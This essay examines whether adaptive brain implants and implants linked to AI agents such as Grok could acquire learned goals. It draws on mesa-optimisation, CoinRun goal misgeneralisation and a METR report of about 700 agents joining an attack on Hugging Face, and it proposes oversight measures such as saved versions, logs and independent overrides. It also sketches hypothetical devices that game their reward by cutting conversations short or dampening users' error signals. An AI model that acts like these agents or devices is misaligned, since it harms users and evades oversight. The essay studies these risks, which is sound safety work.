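Some current implants meet one or two of these conditions. The first three depend on how engineers build the device, so one can largely check them by reading the design. The fourth concerns what training produces, and most of the evidence for it comes from video games.

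### One wrong sentence, three explanations

Suppose a woman tries to say "please stop" and her speech implant outputs "that's fine". The most likely explanation is that the recording was noisy or had drifted, and the decoder misread it. Better electrodes or recalibration would make such errors rarer.

It could also be a proxy failure, in which the recording is clear enough but the decoder's score favours the more common message, as in the two-message example. Somebody then has to change the score, because recalibrating against the same one won't help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives a formal version from Skalse and colleagues,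 who call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Accuracy is hackable in this sense because it ranks "always A" above the even-handed decoder, while the user would rank them the other way round.

The last possibility is a learned goal, an outcome that a trained system keeps pursuing when circumstances change, whether or not its designers intended it. A decoder might come to aim at short conversations, because fewer sentences mean fewer mistakes, and say "that's fine" because it usually makes the nurse leave. If the nurses started double-checking whenever they heard "that's fine", this decoder would, given time to learn, switch to another phrase that made them leave, while a decoder that merely had a bad score would keep saying "that's fine". This is how Kenton and colleagues' test for agents would tell the two apart.

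A device can fail its user badly without having learned a goal. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, applies ideas from AI safety to decoders of scalp recordings, but states that these decoders "are not strategic agents". In one test, an extra training objective made a network better at reconstructing the shape of the brain signal over time but worse at reconstructing its frequencies. The objective covered the signal's shape but not its frequencies, which is enough to explain the result without supposing that the network had a goal of its own.

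### Learning after surgery

Signal drift is a good reason to accept the first premise, because it forces engineers to let the software change after surgery. A cursor decoder that refits itself learns from each day's use. A decoder that used the brain's error signals as its reward would learn from outcomes in the full sense, because the user's reaction to each output would affect which outputs it was more likely to produce later.

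Many implants don't learn from outcomes, though. A commercial adaptive stimulator keeps the thresholds a clinician set, and least-squares refitting doesn't use where the cursor ended up. Gao and colleagues' stimulator controllers did learn from rewards, but only between visits.

That doesn't guarantee that a controller has no goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that after training ends, a system's behaviour depends on what it acquired in training, which may include an objective of its own, rather than on the training objective. So the argument doesn't need the first premise if a device acquires its goal before implantation. Continued learning still matters because it could allow a goal to appear after the last inspection.

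### Rewards that arrive later

Someone with depression cares more about the next month than the next two seconds, so a designer has good reason to reward a stimulator for long-term results. But this also rewards the stimulator for changing the user, or the people around the user, in any way that improves its score.

A hypothetical speech implant learns from corrections and loses a point for each one. On an ordinary day, its user says 20 sentences, the device gets three wrong, and she corrects all three, so it scores −3. On another day, the device says "that's fine, thank you" when she was about to ask for something, and the nurse leaves before she can object. That day ends with 8 sentences instead of 20. One of the other seven contains an error, which she corrects, so the device scores −1, a better score than on the ordinary day.

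A small change to the reward reverses this. If the device also gains a point for every uncorrected sentence, the ordinary day scores 17 − 3 = 14 and the shortened day 7 − 1 = 6. The device now scores higher by keeping people talking, whether or not the user feels like it, although neither designer meant to influence how long visits last.

No implant described so far has an objective like this. The cursor decoder's pointing error is calculated separately for each 20-millisecond step. Gao and colleagues' controllers come closest, because reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over many steps. But their test sessions lasted only minutes, long enough to show that cutting the current now brings the rhythm back later, but far too short to show any effect on a patient over a month.

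An engineer could instead score every output only on its immediate result. This works well for a cursor but less well for a mood stimulator, because the treatment aims at a long-term result. It can also fail without anyone noticing, since Krueger and colleagues found that repeatedly copying the best-scoring learners can restore a long-term incentive that nobody put into the individual learners.

### What a decoder can represent

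A cursor decoder consists of a few hundred weights and one remembered velocity, none of which could represent a fact about a nurse. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the correct output for each input separately "will never be" a system that searches for good outputs. The decoder's weighted sum differs slightly from that kind of model, but it can't search either.

Speech decoders are a better candidate, because they are larger and can keep track of what came before. They may also receive more information than their designers need. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant Turned Her Thoughts Into* reports on the first patient in the Paradromics trial, who used the implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Matt Angle, the company's chief executive, said that the recordings represent words when she tries to say them, imagines saying them,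 and "even if she just listens" to them. If so, they contain traces of what other people say to her. A large enough network with enough memory could, in principle, learn what replies its sentences tend to get.

Networks do pick up information they weren't trained to extract. Bindra trained a program to identify people from the internal values of networks that had been trained on scalp recordings for a different task. It was right 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. This shows that the networks contained the information, but not that they used it. The same uncertainty weakens the third premise for speech decoders, since a decoder may contain traces of the nurse's reply without using them.

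The people who adjust the device are even harder for a decoder to represent. A decoder that receives only brain activity has no record of the clinic, and could at best connect several days of poor performance with the change in its weights that followed. To do that, it would need to retain information from one session to the next. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called a network that stores information in this way "completely hypothetical".

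A language model, by contrast, learns from text that people wrote, so its training consists mostly of predicting what people say and do. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a system able to reason about people, who pursue goals, could reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. This conjecture is a reason to take the third premise more seriously when the decoder has a large language model attached.

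### How much computing fits in a skull

Heat limits what an implant can run. According to *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sirbu, Morley and colleagues, 2025), brain tissue withstands up to 1°C of heating before cells suffer damage. An implant reaches that limit at a few tens of milliwatts, depending on the brain region. HALO, a research processor for implants from Yale University, uses up to 15 milliwatts and handles 46 megabits of data a second.

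To estimate roughly what fits, assume that fetching one weight from memory and multiplying by it uses 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| Program | Weights used per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor decoder, 384 weights, 50 steps a second | 19,200 | about 0.002 milliwatts |
| Small network, 1 million weights, 50 steps a second | 50 million | 5 milliwatts |
| Language model, 1 billion weights, one word a second | 1 billion | 100 milliwatts |

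The language model, small by current standards, would need nearly seven times HALO's maximum power. The assumed energy use could easily be several times too high or too low, and better chips will reduce it, so the limit is not permanent. A smaller network with a million weights would fit within the limit, and networks other than language models can learn to plan.

Most implanted processors could not run an arbitrary network of a million weights. HALO, for example, saves power by dividing its work among specialised units. Ugur and colleagues explain that a specialised processor runs cooler and extends battery life, but the patient may need another operation when a better treatment becomes available. Sirbu and colleagues therefore recommend hardware flexible enough to take wireless updates for at least 12 to 15 years. Such hardware would spare patients surgery, but would also make it easier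 to install a much more capable model than the original.

This limit applies only to the implant. Heat restricts how much data the implant can send, but the outside computer that turns the recordings into words can run as large a model as its owner likes. Stimulators are more likely to do their computing inside the body, because they may have to respond within a fraction of a second and cannot depend on a wireless link. Even so, Gao and colleagues ran their controllers on a tablet. The small size of the chip is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the third premise.

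### How training could produce a goal

Hubinger and colleagues gave a precise form to the older idea that training could create a goal nobody programmed. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser by this definition because its designer did the searching. A cursor decoder isn't one either, because the search for good weights is done by the fitting procedure and not by the weights themselves.

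Training a network is also a search through possible settings of its weights, and it might find settings that make the network run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Its objective is whatever gave good results during training, which need not be the objective the programmers wrote down. They compare this to evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They also caution that a mesa-optimiser is the network itself running a search algorithm, not a second agent hidden inside it.

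Why would training favour this? In their simplified model, training has an amount of effort P to spend and N different kinds of situation to prepare for. Effort spent on ready-made responses has to be divided among all N. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) on building an internal search that contributes x in whichever situation comes up. It then favours the x that gives the largest value of

(P − f(x)) / N + x

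In an invented example where P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best x for two kinds of situation is 1, which raises the total from 500 to 500.5. With 40 kinds, the best x is 20, which raises the total from 25 to 35. A device that does one thing, such as a cursor decoder, therefore gains almost nothing from an internal search. A device that has to handle many kinds of situation, such as a program that operates someone's whole computer, may gain a lot.

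Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and wrote that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They gave an argument and some conditions to watch for, such as varied tasks, large models and memory, but no example.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have since shown part of this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play the game, rewarding it only for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the program still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

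The researchers wanted the agent to reach the coin, and they rewarded it for exactly that. But running right had worked just as well in every training level and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong outcome.

A program's score can hide which goal it has learned. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. This small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding lava and monsters, although its score alone could suggest that it was pursuing the coin with moderate success.

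Varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, since it suggests that designers can prevent the problem with little effort. But they have to know what to vary. In a maze version, where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the program kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region.

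An implant could fail in the same way. Suppose engineers reward a stimulator's controller for reducing tremor, measured at the wrist, and train it only while patients are sitting down. In those sessions, tremor and beta power always fall together, so the controller learns to lower beta power, even though the engineers rewarded the right thing. Later the patient goes for a walk, tremor no longer falls with beta power, and the controller keeps beta power low while the tremor gets worse. Nobody has reported this in a patient, but it is probably the most realistic way a stimulator could learn a goal of its own. That goal would have nothing to do with the clinic or with staying switched on.

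A program that learns to "run right" may have a goal or just a habit. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a program's behaviour, one treating it as an agent pursuing some reward and the other as a device following a fixed rule. If the agent explanation fits better and the intended reward is low, they count it as goal misgeneralisation, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that they never specify how low. They calculated the comparison only in a small grid world. Their further tests in CoinRun favoured "move right" over "move towards a wall", but these don't show whether the program searched for anything, so it may have no goal at all by Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition.

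### Looking inside trained systems

Behaviour alone can't settle that question, so researchers have started to examine what goes on inside the networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The program had no built-in planning procedure. The researchers searched its internal values for concepts useful for planning, traced how it assembled them into plans, and then changed the plans directly, which changed what the program did. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as an ability to play better with more computing time. This is good evidence that training can produce an internal search, which Hubinger and colleagues could only conjecture, although the program planned for the intended outcome.

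Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They described a maze to the model in text and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, the model picked up the useless key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

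That looks like a weak version of the CoinRun result, in which something that usually helps becomes attractive in itself. It might also be ordinary distraction. Arghal and colleagues also read a rough map of the maze and plans of several moves from the model's internal values, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. An engineer could use the same technique to find out whether a speech decoder represents the chance that somebody will correct its next sentence.

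Even so, Arghal and colleagues write that no established method reliably attributes goals to such systems. A system may miss its target because it lacks skill rather than because it has another target. A system with an unintended goal may also behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. A newer question is whether one could predict a system's goal from its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains programs to pursue one object, or first one and then another, and examines which they pursue in unfamiliar settings. The two-stage case resembles a company training a decoder on many people and then refitting it to one patient, who may want it to do something different.

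Each experiment therefore supports only part of the fourth premise. The CoinRun program produced an unintended outcome but wasn't proven to search for it internally, while the Sokoban program searched internally for the intended outcome. The strong form of the premise requires a program that could gain something by influencing a user or the people who trained it, and neither program could. Cursor decoders and threshold stimulators clearly don't satisfy the premise. A small trained controller could satisfy it in the narrow sense of pursuing the wrong brain rhythm. The strong form would need a large model with varied tasks, which nobody builds just to move a cursor.

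### An implant connected to an agent

Developers can connect a decoder to a large model that someone else has already trained. In October 2026, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a trial participant with ALS who can't move or speak. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that he can now silently say "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Grok, the AI system that already drafts replies for a Neuralink volunteer, then takes control of the computer and does the task. In the demonstration it opened YouTube, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026). The article says this is attractive because one task can otherwise take dozens of cursor movements, all of which the user has to watch. With Grok, he gives the task in a sentence and the agent works out the steps.

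The engineers also removed the physical button that someone had to press to start and stop the decoding of speech. Pressing a button becomes difficult for people with ALS as they lose muscle control. The new software instead detects from brain activity when the user is trying to speak. This helps the user, but it also removes the one deliberate physical act between a thought and a program that can operate a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that these features are prototypes tested with one person, and that Neuralink has published no detailed figures on their accuracy or reliability.

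In an early result for speech decoding, one participant in the trial produced 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of them wrong. If errors were independent, a ten-word instruction would be entirely correct only 55% of the time (0.942¹⁰). Many errors would be harmless, and the user can correct text before sending it. But an agent may act on a wrong name or a missing "not" before anyone notices, which would turn a wrong output, the most ordinary of the three failures, into a wrong action.

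This arrangement comes much closer to meeting the four premises than any decoder does. The agent plans over several steps, has learned a great deal about people, and can read whatever is on the screen, which might include an email from the clinic about the next adjustment. The implant is still an input device, so using it instead of a keyboard does not change whether Grok also has a goal that its developers did not intend. But unlike someone at a keyboard, the implant's user may have no quick way to interrupt the agent except through the implant.

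The evidence that agents can exceed their instructions comes from these larger systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Those agents could exchange messages and break into other computers. A cursor decoder can only output two velocities, so it could not do anything comparable, however badly its training went. The incident is relevant to any agent connected to the decoder.

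### "Brain-AI agents"

Synchron has taken a similar path to Neuralink. A news report reposted by Lifeboat describes a chat feature for users of Synchron's implant, built on OpenAI's models. In 2025 the company also demonstrated an implant that let a paralysed man control his home. One model decoded what he wanted, such as turning on the lights or playing music, and Nvidia software worked out how to do it without a separate command for each step.

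Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) expect much more from what they call "brain-AI agents". Such an agent would learn one person's brain patterns and track their mental state. It could then adjust a prosthesis, open applications or speak on the user's behalf without being asked each time. They want the law to hold these systems to the duties of a doctor or lawyer, who must put the patient's or client's interests first. Nearly all of this is about future systems, and they acknowledge that present models cannot read arbitrary thoughts.

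Their most detailed example is a hypothetical implant for someone paralysed in all four limbs. It reads both the intention to reach for an object and the preparatory activity that comes before the person is aware of intending anything. If engineers optimised it purely for performance, they argue, it might come to follow whichever unconscious patterns improve its statistics instead of what the person is trying to do. The fear is reasonable, but by the distinctions above this would be a proxy failure. It would be a learned goal only if the system found new ways to obtain those patterns after someone had blocked the old ones.

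They also fear that an agent could nudge its user towards choices that benefit a third party. If a company trained it to do that, the goal would be the company's, and the device would be working as designed. A user might not care whether the company intended this, but a regulator should, because a dishonest company and a misleading training set need different remedies.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose training the agents on brain data, which would bring the premises together. A large agent that learned from the brain's error signals for weeks would be learning from outcomes over a long period, with a model capable of representing its user. If it also controlled a stimulator, it would have a shortcut. As in the earlier example, a decoder trained on error signals looks more accurate when the detector misses more of its mistakes. Stimulation that weakened the user's reaction to mistakes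 would have the same effect, so training could favour it over making fewer mistakes. Only experiments on such a system could show whether the agent would discover this shortcut and keep pursuing it by other means when someone blocked it, which is the fourth premise.

None of the studies or news reports discussed here describes a system like that, or any implant with a learned goal. This is convincing evidence that the cursor decoders and threshold stimulators in use today have no learned goals, because their formulas cannot contain one. It is weaker evidence about implants connected to large models, because these are very new and nobody has a reliable way to find a learned goal in them.

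## Supervising and stopping a device that changes inside a person

An implant can be hard to supervise even if it has no goal of its own. The user sees more of what it does than anyone else, but the device can affect what they notice, how they judge it and whether they can tell anyone. Stopping the device can cause harm, and removing it requires surgery.

### What the user can report

Users see what their implant produces but, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, cannot easily observe how it interprets their brain signals. They can also misjudge how much they contributed to the result, as Nancy Smith probably did at her piano. Richter quotes Parkinson's patients who said stimulation made them feel "like a robot" or "like an electric doll". A clinician should take such remarks seriously, but cannot tell from them which of the patient's actions the stimulator influenced.

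Richter doesn't expect patients to work this out, since people without implants often don't know what causes their behaviour either. He puts the burden on researchers and developers, who should at least be able to establish what the device does under given conditions. That is fair, but it isn't enough for a speech implant, because the developer can see only the brain signals and the resulting sentence, and only the user knows what she was trying to say.

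If a user speaks only through the implant, any complaint about the decoder has to pass through the decoder, so the worst faults are the ones she is least able to report. A decoder that gets 85% of messages right, with its errors spread at random, would still deliver 85 of every 100 complaints, but one that always outputs "that's fine" would deliver none.

Supervising a mood stimulator poses a different difficulty, because its user may not notice when something is wrong. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One expected psychiatric patients to find automatic adjustment more troubling, because people see a tremor as a malfunction but their mood as part of themselves. These are researchers' guesses, not patients' reports, but the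 distinction between tremor and mood matters for safety. A patient would notice her tremor returning, but she might not suspect the stimulator if it made her slightly too cheerful.

### The patient whose mania depended on stimulation

In a Dutch case, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease received deep brain stimulation and developed a lasting manic state that medication could not control. While the stimulator was on, his doctors did not consider him able to give informed consent. Richter takes the case from the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer, who relied on a report by Leentjens and colleagues in a Dutch medical journal. No learning software appears in the account, so ordinary stimulation was enough to cause the problem.

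While the stimulator was on, the doctors considered the patient incompetent to decide whether to continue the treatment. With it off, he could presumably judge more clearly, but he would have the full symptoms of Parkinson's and would be deciding for a future self who would soon think differently. The philosopher Walter Glannon saw a paradox in this, because an autonomous decision to accept the treatment could leave the patient unable to decide about it later. Kraemer suggested that he might have wanted to keep the stimulation because he felt more himself with it. Richter objects that this is her interpretation and not the patient's testimony.

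One remedy is an advance directive, a statement made before surgery about what should happen if the patient loses the capacity to decide. Richter supports using one in a case like untreatable mania. He rejects using one for a patient whose personality has changed but who can still decide, because he considers removing the implant against their present wishes too great an intrusion, even if they had asked for its removal beforehand.

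These two situations can be hard to tell apart, and learning software would make it harder. The Dutch doctors could compare the man with the stimulator on and off. But if a device changed its own settings slightly every night for a year, no single day's change would be big enough to alarm anyone. So a psychiatrist would need to assess the patient at fixed intervals against a record made before surgery, even if the patient reported no problem.

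The case is also a poor guide to what usually happens. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* argues that people with severe depression are more likely to gain autonomy from deep brain stimulation than to lose it, because depression itself undermines their ability to govern their lives. It offers this as a hypothesis because empirical studies are lacking. Kellmeyer and colleagues urge caution because some patients have developed suicidal thoughts or pathological gambling. The treatment may well benefit most patients, but that doesn't help anyone recognise the exceptions, who may be the last to notice that something has changed.

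### When taking the device away does harm

The case of Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, shows why switching off a device when in doubt is too simple a rule. Doctors diagnosed her with severe epilepsy when she was three, and according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, her seizures left her unable to go to the supermarket alone. In a trial run by the company NeuroVista, she received an implant that warned her of coming seizures. She lived happily with it for three years, but in 2013 the company ran out of money and, as *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* recounts, her neurologist told her that the device would have to come out.

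Researchers interviewed a participant in this trial over six years for *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023). With the implant, she felt more capable of acting and more continuous as a person. After surgeons removed it, she reported lasting trauma. The paper describes her case as the first reported of its kind and as possible evidence that the removal infringed her rights. One case can't show how common such harm is. Her implant only gave her warnings, so a device may become part of how someone lives without acting on the brain directly.

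Switching off an implant can also cause more immediate harm. A Parkinson's patient may be unable to move, and someone who speaks through an implant loses that means of speech. Stopping can mean ending the learning while the device keeps running, returning the device to an earlier version, holding it at fixed settings, switching it off, or removing it. Most of the worry about a device that changes itself concerns the learning, and stopping the learning harms the patient least.

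### Implants that advise and implants that act

Leggett's implant forecast seizures and left the response to her. In *A Threat to Autonomy?*, Gilbert (2015) distinguishes advisory implants like hers from automated ones, which deliver treatment themselves. With an automated implant, the patient consents once, at the start, rather than to each activation. Gilbert holds that the patient must still be able to deactivate the implant at any time.

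In *Mind the accountability gap*, Kellmeyer imagines an epilepsy implant with two settings. In the first, it detects an approaching seizure and gives a small electric shock without telling the patient. In the second, it also shows her a traffic light, so she can get down from a ladder when it turns red. The light gives her more control, but Kellmeyer notes that some people would rather not have a constant reminder of their illness. In interviews cited by Kellmeyer and colleagues, patients' acceptance of such a system depended on how much it disrupted their daily routines.

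Advice can be quite disruptive. Suppose a woman has a seizure in 10 of every 1,000 waking hours. The warning light turns red before nine of those seizures, but also in 10% of the other 990 hours. She then sees red in 108 hours, and only one in twelve of those brings a seizure. If she obeys every warning, she gives up cycling for 108 hours to avoid nine dangerous ones. If she learns to ignore the light, she may be cycling when a seizure comes. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018) argues more generally that keeping patients in the decision loop can improve their lives but carries its own ethical risks.

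It also changes who is to blame. Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that a patient who ignores a red warning light may be morally and legally accountable for the accident that follows, but a patient whose implant shows her nothing cannot be, even though she accepted the device and its general risks. If that implant misses a seizure and someone gets hurt, responsibility could fall on the programmer, the manufacturer and the regulator that approved the device. It may be spread so thinly among them that nobody can be held to account, which Kellmeyer and colleagues call an accountability gap.

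One way to close the accountability gap is to say that engineers decide how much discretion a device has and so remain accountable for everything it does. Kellmeyer and colleagues mention this argument, which is convincing for a stimulator with fixed thresholds but less so for a decoder that has refitted itself for years. The decoder's weights then come mostly from one user's brain activity, which the engineers never saw. But the engineers chose the refitting rule, its limits and the tests an update has to pass. It seems reasonable to hold them responsible for those choices, much as we hold an employer responsible for how it trains and supervises its staff.

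Sirbu and colleagues worry that, under criminal law, someone who commits a crime with a brain-controlled arm could escape conviction because no part of their body moved. They propose treating the neural activity that started the movement as the criminal act. That might work for an arm that follows its user closely. With shared control, however, the user's brain may start a movement while the software decides where the arm goes. A court would then need a record of both commands to determine how much each contributed.

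### A condition for delegating decisions

Richter proposes that a patient may leave operational or strategic choices to an implant if this preserves or increases her own autonomy. For strategic choices, she must also be able to "comprehend, assess, challenge, or interrupt" what the device does.

A sensible reading of the "or" is that the patient must always be able to interrupt the device, and that she or someone she trusts must be able to find out what it has been doing and object. Taken literally, the "or" would make an off switch enough, but Cora might see no reason to use hers, and stimulation had impaired the judgement the Dutch patient would have needed to use his. If the patient had to be able to do all four things, hardly anyone could use a speech implant, because few people could understand its network.

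Epilepsy implants and the experimental stimulator for walking have to deliver each pulse before a patient could assess or challenge it. Richter accepts that a device should act automatically when there is no time to gather information, provided the patient can override it when there is time.

The condition can still apply to the rule the device follows. Before surgery, a patient can learn that her implant will send a pulse whenever it detects a certain pattern, and decide whether she wants that. She has no say over any single pulse, but she and her neurologist can later review how often the device sent one, and she can have the rule changed or switched off.

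The patient's consent and her doctor's review cover the device's rule only while that rule stays the same. If the software has been rewriting it, the rule she agreed to in March may no longer exist in September. For a fast device, controlling changes to the rule therefore matters more than controlling each act, and most of the technical safeguards are ways to control those changes.

### Fixed limits and saved versions

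The simplest safeguard is a limit that the learning software cannot alter. A learned controller for a Parkinson's stimulator could work within the limits on electrical current that clinicians already set. A robotic arm could have a maximum speed and force. Such limits hold even when nobody understands what the software has learned.

Limits on stimulation protect only against the dangers that someone thought of. A maximum current doesn't restrict how often the device uses it, so a stimulator may also need a limit on the total daily dose. A current that is safe for movement also doesn't guarantee a normal mood. Where doctors have enough reference data, as they do for Parkinson's disease, Sirbu and colleagues recommend allowing stimulation only up to a "normal" threshold. They concede that what counts as normal for mental states depends partly on a person's own values and life story.

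A stricter safeguard is to freeze the decoder's weights after surgery. But because the signals drift, many users would certainly lose accuracy to avoid an uncertain risk. Letting the decoder change but saving each version is more practical, because a clinician can then restore an earlier one.

Saving every version of a small decoder takes little storage. A table of 384 weights takes up about 1.5 kilobytes at four bytes per weight, so ten years of nightly versions would fit in less than 6 megabytes. A network with a million weights would need nearly 15 gigabytes over the same period, so its archive might include only one version a week. Sirbu and colleagues caution that an implant's memory wears out after a certain number of writes, which is another reason to keep the archive on an outside computer.

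Restoring an earlier version is harder on an implant than on a laptop, because the user has changed too. Her signals have drifted since the old version was in use, and she may have learned habits that suit the new one. Last night's version will probably still work, but one from three months ago may leave her unable to steer, at least until she relearns it or someone corrects the averages. A clinic therefore needs a recent version that works and an older one to compare it with. Switching versions must also be safe. Sirbu and colleagues insist that a failed update must never disable an implant until a surgeon can reset it.

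### Testing an update before it takes control

An engineer can run a new decoder alongside the old one and compare their outputs before the new one controls anything. This catches large errors, but it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new outputs, so a prompted test with the user should follow.

Bad updates can pass short tests by luck. Suppose an update passes if it gets at least 45 of 50 prompted messages right. A decoder whose true accuracy is only 85% will still pass about 22% of the time. If the software generates a different update of this quality every night, the chance that at least one passes within a week is more than 80%. Longer tests reduce the problem but tire the user. Updating less often also reduces it, with no disadvantage to her as long as the present version still works.

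Engineers should also compare each update with a fixed standard, such as the performance the user and clinician agreed on at the start, rather than with the previous version. If a rule allows each version to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates can lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rule.

Engineers sometimes hope to replace such tests with a mathematical guarantee, and a preprint from July 2026 by Bindra shows how little one kind of guarantee can be worth. It states that

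‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ Lε

Here x is the recorded signal, δ is a disturbance no larger than ε, and m(x) is the list of scores the decoder gives to the possible commands. L is a number computed from the decoder's weights. Under this guarantee, known as a robustness certificate, a small disturbance can change the scores only by a limited amount.

Suppose a decoder gives "left hand" a score of 3 and "right hand" a score of 2, L is 40 and ε is 0.25. The certificate then guarantees that the scores can't move by more than 10. If a disturbance moves them by 2, the certificate holds, but the decoder may choose the wrong hand. The scores would have to be about 14 apart (√2 × 10) to guarantee that the choice doesn't change.

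Bindra tested this on recordings from nine people who had imagined four kinds of movement. The certificate held for all nine. But when he altered the signals slightly, in the way most likely to cause mistakes, a small network's accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, from 59.4% to 33.7%. Guessing would give 25%. The stricter test, which requires the scores to be far enough apart, could not guarantee any of the answers. Two older types of decoder lost 33.5 and 24.4 points under the same attack. Ordinary disturbances could be just as harmful, since strong noise in one frequency band lowered the network's accuracy to 27.6%.

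All of these recordings came from the scalp. Bindra tested no implants and no decoders that adapt during use, and he acknowledges that a tighter way of calculating L might narrow the gap. The result shows that a regulator should ask what a certificate guarantees, though it doesn't show that implants are this fragile. A limit on how far the output can move is useful for a cursor, because a small change in velocity is a small error, but it may be meaningless for a choice between words or commands. Because L depends on the weights, a certificate for a decoder that refits itself no longer applies after the next update.

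### When the device is unsure

Another safeguard is to have the device do nothing when it is uncertain. How certain it should be depends on what a mistake would cost. If an unwanted action costs F and a missed one costs M, the device should act when the probability that the user needs the action is above

F / (F + M)

If an unwanted wheelchair movement is 50 times as bad as a short delay, the chair should move only when the probability that the user intended the movement is at least 98%. For an epilepsy implant, a missed seizure may be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary pulse. The implant should then act whenever the probability of a seizure is above 2%, so a rule to do nothing when in doubt would make the implant worse.

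If the current in a Parkinson's stimulator drops to zero, the symptoms can return, so it isn't obvious what counts as doing nothing. It is safer for the device to go back to the last settings a clinician approved and keep them.

The rule also relies on the device estimating its own uncertainty accurately. The estimate is based on past data, so it may be too confident if the device's signals have drifted. Engineers can check this by comparing the device's stated confidence with its results. If it reports 98% confidence in each of 1,000 commands and 100 of them are wrong, the threshold isn't providing the intended protection. The patient should also have a say in setting F and M, because how much worse a false alarm is than a missed warning depends on the patient's life.

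### Records of what the device did

Without records, nobody can apply Richter's condition afterward or settle who was responsible. A useful log would include each output, the version of the software that produced it, the user's command before any assistance, and every correction or override.

Raw signals would take up about 500 gigabytes a day at the HALO processor's full data rate, which is too much to keep. Firing rates from 192 electrodes, stored 50 times a second in one byte each, would take about 0.8 gigabytes a day. A cursor's two velocities would take only about 17 megabytes a day. So a device could keep all its commands and save the fuller recordings only around errors, overrides and updates. Sirbu and colleagues recommend storage on the device, mainly for privacy and to bridge lost connections, and that storage could also hold these records.

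The log also has to be readable. Sirbu and colleagues want separate documentation for manufacturers, clinicians and patients. The manufacturer's version would be detailed enough for regulators to supervise the device and courts to assign liability after a malfunction, which would narrow the accountability gap. The patient's version would tell patients how to monitor their own neural activity and what data their doctors receive.

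But a log that helps an investigator is also a detailed record of someone's brain activity. According to Sirbu and colleagues, an earlier study identified seven contemporary interfaces that did not encrypt their stored or transmitted data. They recommend encrypting whatever leaves the implant, as far as its power allows, and giving clinicians the data they need for treatment without round-the-clock surveillance. They also think patients should be able to withhold data throughout their care, not only when they agree to the operation. Withholding data may make a patient's device harder to supervise, but that should be her choice once the consequences have been explained to her.

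### An override that bypasses the decoder

The user needs a way to stop the device that doesn't depend on the software she wants to stop. She might hold her eyes closed for two seconds, press a switch with a muscle she still controls, or have a carer press one for her. The software that replaced the physical button for Neuralink's participant relies on the same implant, so it is not an independent override.

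An override should do more than switch the device off. Otherwise, a woman who wants her speech implant to stop completing her sentences would have to give up speaking through it. A first signal could suspend the software's assistance and leave the user in direct control. A second could return the device to its last approved version, and only a third would switch it off.

Some people, such as patients with ALS who can no longer move even their eyes, have no way to signal except through the implant. Someone else has to control their override, which gives that person considerable power over what the patient can say. A partial alternative is to let the riskier functions expire. For example, the device might stop drafting replies after an hour and return to letter-by-letter spelling unless the user renews the permission.

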